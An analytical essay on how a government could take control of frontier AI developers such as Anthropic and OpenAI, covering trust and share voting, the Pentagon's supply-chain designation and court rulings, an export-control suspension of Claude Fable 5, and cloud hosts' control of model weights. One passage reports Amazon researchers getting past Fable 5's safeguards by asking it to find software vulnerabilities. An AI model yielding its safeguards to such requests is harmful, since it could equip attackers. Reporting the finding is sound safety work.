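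The trustees are supposed to be independent, with no financial interest in Anthropic and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs them. The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, but must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so the founders would probably hear of an attempt to reshape the trust before it succeeded.

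The trust has no authority to manage Anthropic or set its strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust also can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

Inside Founder LLC, each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide. If there is no majority, the Class F votes generally follow the proportions in which the Class A shareholders voted. For example, if one founder left and the other six split evenly, the ordinary shareholders would settle the question.

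### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. They would most likely do so by voting together to change the trust's powers. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits and can vote only on certain protections in the charter.

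Anthropic's charter seems to have allowed something similar while the company was private. An earlier version, which the online post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reproduces, offered two routes. The first required agreement from the founders, holders of half of the earliest preferred shares and holders of 75 per cent of the other voting preferred shares. The second required 85 per cent of all general votes. Outside investors had a large say under both. If Mowshowitz is right, the listing moved that say to people who work at Anthropic.

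If a government won over the trust, its control would depend heavily on the procedure for overruling the trust. Under Delaware law, a company's board normally has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. If overruling the trust takes an amendment, four directors friendly to the government could decline to propose one. If the charter lets founders and employees act without the board, the same four directors could lose their seats soon after taking them. Officials can check the procedure in advance, since a listed company has to attach its charter to its public filings.

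### When the founders leave

The founders' majority is temporary. Once most of the seven have left, the Class F share disappears, and ordinary shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, although he considers it a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The board also divides at that point into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. Companies once used staggered terms to slow down hostile buyers, who had to win several annual elections to change a board.

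Until then, each departure leaves fewer founders in control of the Class F share. Today, four of the seven founders can decide how it votes. It would still take four if six founders remained, but three if five remained and, if the share still existed, two if three remained. Someone seeking the founders' cooperation would therefore have fewer people to persuade once two of them had resigned.

Once the share is gone, a state could buy general votes on the stock market and expect them to count. But if the three ordinary seats were spread across the three groups, the state would need up to three annual meetings to fill them, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

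### Entering the company, the trust or both

No government has tried to take over Anthropic, so this analysis is hypothetical and based on its share structure. Suppose Congress passes a law that lets an administrator take over whichever body the law names.

If the law names only Anthropic, PBC, the administrator replaces the board and reaches the operating company at once, with no holding company to pass instructions through and no sister company that could claim the models. Anthropic has subsidiaries abroad, including an Irish company that contracts with European customers, but the parent is the obvious holder of the weights and keys. With the staff's help, the administrator could lock a model or stop a training run that day.

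The administrator would also take on Anthropic's bills. At the end of September the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and roughly $70 billion was due within a year. Suppliers have contractual rights if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. A new board that repudiated many of those contracts would lose the chips that the takeover was meant to control.

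The trust would still hold the Class T share. It could remove the government's people from the trust's four seats and elect its own, and Founder LLC could refill the other three. To last more than a few days, the takeover would need a clause suspending the voting rights of both. FINMA had prepared a similar suspension of shareholders' rights at Credit Suisse.

If the law names only the trust, the administrator gets the Class T share but not the company's engineers. A government could also try this route without a law, with the support of three of the four sitting trustees, who make a majority. Those three could fill the vacant position and decline to renew the fourth trustee's term within the year. They could then elect new directors, who could dismiss the chief executive and give orders to the staff.

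This would take longer than entering the company, and it could fail at several points. One of the four seats needs the additional approval, and the founders and employees could overrule the trust. Even if an outsider obtained the Class T share, the directors would still be bound by Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Now that Anthropic is listed, an investor with $2 million of shares can sue over that duty. That was about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November, and thousands of investors probably hold that many.

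State attorneys general would be of less help at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where they supervise the foundation as a charity. When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it called it a Delaware purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. The company gave the power to enforce the trust to itself and to groups of long-standing shareholders.

If the law names both the company and the trust, the administrator can run Anthropic and the trust can't undo it. Founder LLC would still elect three directors and hold a majority of votes on general matters such as a merger. The founders would also keep the company's most senior jobs unless the administrator dismissed them.

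| Body entered | What the government gets | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, PBC | Staff, keys, contracts and probably the weights, immediately | The trust and Founder LLC, by electing new directors |
| The trust | Up to four directors, after some weeks | Founders and employees together |
| Both | The company and most of its board | Perhaps founders and employees |
| Anthropic, PBC, with all outside votes suspended | Everything the company has | Courts and Congress |

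The last design, a single point of entry, would be simpler at Anthropic than at OpenAI because officials would not have to guess which company holds the models. It would still not cover the copies of Claude that cloud partners host.

A government that preferred persuasion would have to win over three trustees and four founders, who together can choose nearly the whole board. They seem unlikely to agree. Dario Amodei, who had already faced some political pressure, said in a statement on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend "to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

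### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and the negotiations broke down early in 2026.

In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline, threatening to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. When the deadline passed, the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

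The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. The order would have bound Anthropic directly, without involving its board, the trust or its customers. It is doubtful that the Act reaches that far. The government normally uses it to get priority for an existing product. Making engineers retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks comes closer to ordering a new product that the company does not wish to make. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is small for a company of Anthropic's size, but the prison term might deter its executives from refusing.

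This threat came closer than anything else Washington considered in 2026 to dictating how a model behaves. Carrying it out would have depended on engineers whose employer was objecting to it.

### A blacklist addressed to customers

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The formal designations came in March under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) and section 3252 of the defence code, a procurement provision the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

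Neither designation ordered Anthropic to do anything. They applied to the Pentagon and the companies that work for it, and they harmed Anthropic by shrinking its market. As first announced, the measure was supposed to make every military contractor cut its commercial ties with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so if officials had enforced the February wording literally, Anthropic might have lost much of the computing power that Claude runs on, and the government would have shut down a developer without giving it any orders.

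*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a client note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the effect on contractors as legal risk and service disruption. A company that had built Claude into a product for the military had to remove it or risk breaching its contract, although it had no part in the dispute.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations separately, so reports that it won in August and reports that the litigation was continuing in November are both accurate. Challenges under FASCSA go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., whereas the section 3252 case began before Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco.

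Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and gave her judgment on 27 August. She upheld four of Anthropic's five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She found that Anthropic's public statements about surveillance and weapons were a substantial motive for the designation, which made it retaliation for protected speech. An internal Pentagon memorandum had cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason to raise its risk level. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a chance to respond, and that its risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of how the technology works. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* adds that the government kept working closely with Anthropic after calling it a threat, which weakened the government's case.

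The appeals court reached the opposite result on FASCSA on 25 September, by two votes to one. The government argued that the military could not rely on a tool whose maker decides which missions it will support. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found this fear reasonable because Anthropic trains Claude, builds restrictions into it, and could in theory change it through updates. The court also cited cases in which Claude had refused tasks the government wanted done, although Anthropic had later resolved these cases. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but read the statute as applying to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons.

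Anthropic had argued that FASCSA requires a finding of malice, which Hegseth never made, and that an immediate designation was not the only reasonable option. It also maintains that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a person. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, agreed with Anthropic about the statute, writing that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

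Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, and the appeals judges wrote that they did not disagree with Judge Lin's conclusions. They also could not have overturned her judgment, because appeals from San Francisco go to a different court. The decisions are harder to reconcile on the constitutional questions, because Judge Lin accepted Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, while the appeals court rejected such claims about a designation that arose from the same dispute.

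The majority argues convincingly that the Pentagon has the right to stop using Claude, but less convincingly that a blacklist was needed. Nearly every software supplier can update its product, so that ability does not set Anthropic apart. Anthropic stands out for stating its limits openly, and a department that dislikes a supplier's limits can buy from someone else. The government can answer that a contractor might build Claude into a larger system and sell that system to the military, which would then own equipment that could refuse a task in combat. Switching chatbots in the Pentagon's own offices would not prevent that, but a rule for contractors would.

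By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling. For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, and contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers. These restrictions are much narrower than those Hegseth announced in February.

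### What pressure through customers achieved

The Pentagon contract's full value of $200 million was little more than 1 per cent of the $17 billion that Anthropic took in between July and September 2026. Anthropic had told the court that the wider damage to its business and reputation could reach billions of dollars. The damage may be that large, but investors still paid a record sum for its shares eight weeks after it lost in Washington.

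The designation achieved its stated purpose of removing Claude from the Pentagon's work, but the Pentagon still did not have the model it had originally wanted. Nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic was still defending its restrictions in court.

Other developers might not hold out as long. A company that earned half its revenue from defence contractors could face ruin within three months. Pressure through customers works best on developers that already depend on the government. The government can increase that pressure by extending a ban from its own purchases to everything its contractors buy, as it tried to do in its February announcement. Judge Lin's ruling makes another attempt riskier, at least when officials publicly say they are punishing a critic.

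During the litigation, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version made for government use, after deployment. So the Pentagon had a working model that Anthropic could not tamper with unnoticed, but the model still would not do everything the Pentagon wanted, because Anthropic had trained some of the refusals into it. A state that seized only the weights would face the same limit.

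### The Commerce Department's letter and Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June stemmed from a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter relied on export-control law, which Commerce administers and which is unrelated to procurement. It arrived eleven weeks after Judge Lin first blocked the Pentagon's measures, but the timing alone doesn't establish a link.

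American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens in the United States. An order about exports could therefore cover people inside the country, potentially including Anthropic's own foreign researchers. It is less clear that a customer who types questions into Claude receives any technology, because the weights never leave the server. A court might have had to decide that question if Anthropic had refused to comply.

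The order was hard to apply only to foreign users. A company that can't check each user's nationality must either breach the order or withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans. The restriction would also affect business customers who reach Claude through a cloud partner, because they have foreign employees.

Anthropic appears to have resumed selling Fable after the suspension, because Mowshowitz lists customers' worries about how the model retains their data among the company's problems in the third quarter. Quarterly revenue still grew by 47 per cent.

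| Measure in 2026 | Legal basis | Who had to obey | Effect on partners and customers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to compel supply, February | Defense Production Act | Anthropic | None | The government chose the designation instead |
| Designation, February and March | Section 3252 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Contractors were to cut ties with Anthropic | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
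| Parallel designation, March | FASCSA | The Pentagon and its contractors | No Claude in Pentagon work | Upheld on 25 September; Anthropic is challenging the ruling |
| Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export-control law | Anthropic | Foreign users lost access | Fable apparently back on sale by the third quarter |

Commerce got a quicker result than the Pentagon because it wrote to the company that could switch the models off. The trust and the founders kept all their powers, since an order to stop does not depend on who elects the board. The order worked on a company that was willing to comply, but if the directors had refused, the department could only have sought penalties in court and could not have replaced the board.

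## Microsoft, Amazon and Google as hosts and licensees of other companies' models

The Commerce Department addressed its June letter to Anthropic, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also selling Claude Fable 5 to their own cloud customers. Amazon ran its copies in accounts that Anthropic's staff could not enter, and withdrew the model because Anthropic asked it to. A government that takes over a developer can't count on partners to comply with such a request, since a partner may have a contractual right to keep selling the model or a commercial reason to delay withdrawing it.

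### Four ties between a developer and a cloud company

A cloud company can have several ties to an AI developer at once, and each puts it in a different position during a takeover.

- **Shares** entitle the cloud company to part of the developer's value and sometimes to votes, but not to a copy of the model.
- **Renting out computing power** makes it a landlord. The developer's own staff load the weights onto the machines and run them, while the landlord can switch the machines off.
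- **Hosting** means that the cloud company runs a copy itself and sells access to its own customers. It keeps a fee and passes the rest of the price to the developer.
- **A licence** gives it a legal right to use the technology for as long as the contract lasts, perhaps in its own products.

A host also needs the developer's permission, but that permission can cover only the sale of access on agreed terms. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is much broader.

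### Microsoft's licence from OpenAI

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in 2019. The deal made Microsoft the only company that could sell OpenAI's technology to businesses and the only cloud provider OpenAI could use, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. OpenAI came to need more computing power than Microsoft could supply. After almost a year of difficult negotiations, the two companies agreed new terms on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its reorganisation, and amended them on 27 April 2026.

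| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Rights to research | Until an expert panel verifies AGI, or 2030 if sooner | Not mentioned |
| Rights to model weights | Microsoft keeps them | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Access for software developers only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud, but first on Azure unless Microsoft can't and chooses not to support the product |
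| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |

The April terms come from Microsoft (2026), which also announced that it would stop paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. The companies did not mention the research rights or the expert panel, so the October terms on both may still apply, or an unpublished clause may have replaced them.

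Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI in October 2025, and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* still gave that figure in April, although OpenAI had sold new shares in March. If the sale diluted Microsoft in the same proportion as the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft would now hold about 23 per cent.

The October statement is the best public evidence on whether Microsoft may possess the weights. It defined research rights as covering the confidential methods for developing models, and models meant only for research or internal use. Under the statement, Microsoft also kept its rights to model weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, which are not part of research rights. The early expiry date for research rights therefore doesn't apply to the weights of a commercial model.

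Microsoft also seems able to run its copies of OpenAI's models by itself. Its Azure documentation has described them as running in Microsoft's own environment, with no connection to the services OpenAI operates. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights and the capability to continue the work.

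Microsoft can therefore probably hold the weights of OpenAI's commercial models and use them through 2032 without asking for consent again. The contract is not public and may contain exceptions, such as a right for OpenAI to end the licence if Microsoft broke its terms or if either company changed hands. The October statement also promised "appropriate safety guardrails" on models developed after AGI but did not explain them.

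A government that installed new directors at OpenAI could not use them to cancel this contract, which they would inherit. It would need a law suspending the licence, or an order to Microsoft. Bank resolution law has rules that keep a supplier's contract from ending at a bad moment, but a state trying to halt an AI model would need a rule that suspends a partner's contract.

For models that OpenAI uses only internally, Microsoft has just a research right, which lapses no later than 2030 if the October terms still stand. It is unclear from the statement whether Microsoft receives copies of these models, so in an emergency officials would have to ask both companies.

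The end of Microsoft's exclusivity could also lead to more licensees. PPC Land notes that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching its agreement with Microsoft.

### OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud

Amazon was the first large company to benefit. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft for its customers, describes the deal that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced with OpenAI in February 2026. The deal made AWS the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

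The deal conflicted with Microsoft's exclusive rights, which were due to last until OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Index.vn. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but didn't sue, and the April amendment settled the matter. AWS has since offered customers GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI also runs some of its own services on Google's cloud, under a deal from the summer of 2025.

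An order to OpenAI Group PBC and its three operating companies would therefore leave out at least two companies that sell access to OpenAI's models, Microsoft and Amazon. Google's position is different if it only rents machines to OpenAI, because OpenAI's staff would operate the copies of the models on those machines.

### Anthropic's three clouds and its other landlords

Anthropic sells Claude through all three of the big American clouds and buys computing power from each. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum purchases in the amended prospectus of early November as $121.3 billion from Google, $110.0 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. A week earlier, the figure for Google was $114.5 billion, to be spent through 2033, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic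 grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips, from Google and other providers, between 2028 and 2031.

The Amazon contract lasts until April 2036, and Anthropic can cancel it only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to NDTV Profit. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference. A government-appointed board would therefore have little bargaining power, because it couldn't threaten to take its business elsewhere. It is unclear from the reported terms whether Amazon may end the contract if a state takes control of Anthropic.

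Some companies that supply AI developers with computing power are not cloud companies in the usual sense. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with it. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, reports that either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, and estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction from press reports and public records, describes a planned debt deal of about $36 billion in which a company created for the purpose would buy TPUs from Google and lease them to Anthropic, for data centres in places such as New York, Texas and Louisiana. One company would own the chips in those buildings and another might own the site, so a takeover plan would have to cover both to keep the machines running.

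Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, which it will release in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Much of its investment is in convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* calculates that Amazon would own about 23.8 per cent of Anthropic if it converted every note, compared with the 14.7 per cent expected after the listing. Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its holding. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the listing, and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

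Anthropic also depends on the three clouds for customers. Sales through the clouds made up 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The clouds bill these customers and then pay Anthropic, so a new board at Anthropic would have to wait for money from companies it did not control.

### Whether investors could block a takeover or gain from one

None of these investors could vote down a takeover. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at board meetings. Microsoft can vote its OpenAI shares on dismissing a director, which requires two-thirds of the vote. If Microsoft has about 23 per cent and the foundation about 22 per cent, they can together block the other investors from dismissing a director, but they could not block a removal by statute.

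The investors could sue for compensation, and Amazon would still be a creditor through its notes even if a takeover cancelled every share. But the investors would have more influence as suppliers, because an official negotiating with Amazon would worry much less about a lawsuit over share values than about losing the chips Claude runs on.

If the US government halted OpenAI's own products but left Microsoft's licence untouched, Microsoft could profit by selling the same models to customers OpenAI could no longer serve. But it would lose a great deal as OpenAI's supplier, because the halt would threaten its income from its agreements with OpenAI and the money OpenAI owes it. Ámbito reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from those agreements between July and September 2026, almost 11 per cent of its revenue, and that OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion at the end of the quarter.

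Google's position is more complicated because it invests in Anthropic, supplies it, resells its models and competes with it through Gemini. Each role makes commercial sense for Google. Anthropic is a very large buyer of Google's chips and data-centre capacity. Customers who prefer Claude can stay on Google Cloud, which takes a fee. If Claude wins business from Gemini, Google's shares in Anthropic gain value. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms and could favour their own models.

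If officials halted Claude, Google could offer Gemini to the same cloud customers that day. It would also risk losing $121.3 billion of promised computing purchases and a stake that was worth $125 billion to $140 billion at the prices Anthropic proposed before its listing. The potential loss looks larger than the gain, but a government would still need to check Google's advice about whether to stop a rival's model.

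Amazon has already given the US government information of this kind. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and that their report led to the June order. Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took concerns to senior officials. Amazon sells AI models of its own, but it also had a large financial stake in Anthropic, which weakens the suspicion that it simply wanted to hurt a competitor. Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's holding at $74.2 billion on the basis of a February funding round, and Amazon's first-quarter profits had included large paper gains on it.

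### Where the hosted weights are and who holds the keys

AWS's *Data protection* describes how AWS hosts other developers' models on Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting access to them. In each region where Bedrock operates, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and the developers can't access them. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's inference and training software into the accounts.

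AWS keeps its copy of a developer's model in an account the developer can't enter, mainly so that the developer can't read what customers type. After a takeover, the developer's government-appointed board would also be unable to log in to delete the copy or check that AWS had stopped using it. Google and Microsoft may organise their hosting differently.

No public document shows who controls the encryption keys to the weights of Claude or OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock, so it is unclear whether the developers could cut off those copies. Chips need decrypted weights to run a model. In the simplest arrangement, the host has the key and can decrypt the file whenever it starts a server, indefinitely. In a stricter one, the file stays encrypted in storage, and the developer's own computers release the key only to a chip that can prove it is running approved software. The developer could then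 refuse the next request, and the hosted copy would fail when its servers restarted.

A host can shut down a model on its own, because it controls the service and the machines. If it has the keys, it could also keep the model running after the developer objected, or copy the weights to another site, though the hosting contract presumably forbids both. It could do little to improve the model. Bedrock's accounts include training software that lets customers adapt some models to their own tasks, but Amazon lacks the developer's research staff, original data and records.

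In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS advertises "zero operator access" for Bedrock, a security design meant to keep its employees away from customers' prompts and answers, with exceptions for certain models. A government can't tell from this whether AWS, as a company, could move or keep a developer's weights.

The developer may not know how customers are using a hosted copy. For some models, AWS reviews stored prompts and answers itself and doesn't share them with the developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic applies stricter rules to its strongest models. Fable 5.1, released in September, carries extra policies on data retention, safety review and access wherever customers buy it (AWS 2026). AWS and Anthropic have also built a system that lets eligible customers keep the retained data in a cloud environment they control. Officials investigating misuse of the model might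 therefore have to ask Anthropic, the host and the customer for different parts of the evidence.

AWS also sells Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, its separate American regions for public bodies and regulated industries, so the US government can buy access to a copy that a large federal contractor operates. An administration that had fallen out with Anthropic might find AWS easier to instruct than Anthropic's board. It would get a working model, but one that would gradually become outdated and would have the same trained-in refusals that frustrated the Pentagon.

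### Reaching every copy of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a good example because officials have already tried to restrict it. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Yun (2026), on the AWS News Blog, announced that it was available on Bedrock in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, in North America, South America, Europe and Asia Pacific. AWS operates Bedrock, while Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, according to AI Radar's *AWS announces Claude Fable 5, the first generally available Mythos-class model* (2026), an automated digest of AWS announcements. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for AI models, also sold Fable 5.

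| Company to bind | Where customers get Fable 5 | Who operates the copy | What an order to Anthropic alone achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, PBC | Claude apps, its own developer service, Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Binds the operator directly |
| Amazon Web Services | Bedrock | AWS | Anthropic has to ask AWS |
| Google | Google Cloud | Probably Google | Anthropic has to ask Google |
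| Microsoft | Microsoft Foundry | Unclear | Anthropic may have to ask Microsoft |

A state that wanted legal control over every commercially hosted copy would need to bind Microsoft, Amazon and Google, not only the developer. An order to Microsoft might be unnecessary. When Claude arrived in Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic's documentation described it as running on Anthropic's infrastructure, with Azure handling access and billing. If Fable 5 worked the same way, Microsoft had no copy to stop. Officials would still be wise to include Microsoft until someone had checked.

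The list leaves out companies that resell Claude without running it, because they lose access when the copy behind them stops. It also leaves out companies such as SpaceX that rent machines to Anthropic, because Anthropic's own staff can stop any copy of Fable 5 running on those machines. The state would need to bind the machines' owner as a fifth company if it wanted to seize them, or to prevent the owner from switching them off while officials were trying to use the model. Binding all these companies would not help the state find copies that thieves had taken or that Anthropic keeps for research.

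The United States could reach all four companies mostly by sending each a letter, because all of them are American. Other governments could do much less. Sweden could stop the Bedrock servers in Stockholm, but the copy of the model in Virginia would keep running. British ministers could order local companies to stop selling Fable 5, but Claude Platform on AWS would remain available from other countries unless Anthropic or AWS blocked British users.

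An American order would reach Amazon's data centres in Stockholm indirectly. Amazon's contracts with European customers usually run through a Luxembourg subsidiary, and local companies own and staff its European data centres. Amazon can instruct all of these companies through its shareholdings and shut down software remotely. That would probably be enough in an ordinary case, but it might not be if a European government ordered the local company to keep the model available. The local managers would then be caught between two states, as at Nexperia's Dongguan plant.

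A European Commission spokesman said the June suspension reinforced Europe's need for technological sovereignty. AWS has opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, which has its own local management and is designed to keep operating if it loses contact with the rest of AWS. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says that services in the sovereign cloud may differ from those in other regions, and doesn't confirm that the model is available there. If a frontier model were running there, a company-wide shutdown order from Seattle might not reach it.

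### Whether the developer can switch off the copies itself

The events of June support the view that these extra entry points are unnecessary, because one letter to one company removed Fable 5 from several clouds in an evening. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only to Anthropic's chief executive. The letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records that AWS posted a notice at 9:26 p.m. saying Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Microsoft Foundry and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, lost Fable 5 at the same time.

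A host has good reasons to comply with such a request. It wants the developer's next model, and refusing might breach its contract or break the law. A developer taken over by the state would still make these requests, with the government's backing.

The notice also shows that AWS cut off access on Bedrock at Anthropic's request. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source close to Anthropic told *Fortune* the government had allowed 90 minutes for the shutdown. AWS posted its notice about four hours after the letter arrived, though it may have cut access before telling customers. Either way, the timing on Bedrock depended on AWS, which had received no order of its own as far as the public record shows.

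Amazon was also an unusually willing host, since its own researchers had warned of the danger. A partner that disputed the danger, or whose customers would suffer badly from a shutdown, might ask for a court order before complying. AWS tells customers that it won't retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, so complying with a request to withdraw the model permanently before then would break that commitment.

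Revoking access to a model is a smaller step than securing its weights. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Bedrock again the next day. AWS could have restored it that quickly only if the model's files had stayed on its systems or Anthropic could redeliver them within hours. A government worried about theft or secret use would have wanted to know which of these was true, and only AWS could have shown it the deployment accounts.

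Commercial contracts can slow a developer even when the other company has no copy of its models. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought and later renamed Grok Build. OpenAI proposed a cut-off on 12 November, let the date pass, and in December agreed to continue with stronger protections, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. An emergency would justify faster action, but a partner could point to its notice period and demand compensation.

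A single order to the developer is probably enough for a short halt if the developer cooperates, and sending copies to the hosts would take almost no extra effort. If the developer refuses, the hosts become the better point of entry. Orders to Amazon, Google and Microsoft would cut off the channels that brought Anthropic nearly half its revenue. Those companies also rent Anthropic much of the computing power behind its own apps, so officials could stop a large part of the remaining service by ordering them to withdraw it. Claude would then run mainly on machines rented from other companies, such as SpaceX.

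Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is the clearest case in which a developer may be unable to stop a host from running its models. Amazon withdrew Fable 5 at Anthropic's request, but Microsoft could refuse a similar request from OpenAI by citing rights that last through 2032. Unless the unpublished contract lets OpenAI suspend those rights, a state that wanted Microsoft to stop running its copies would have to order Microsoft to do so.
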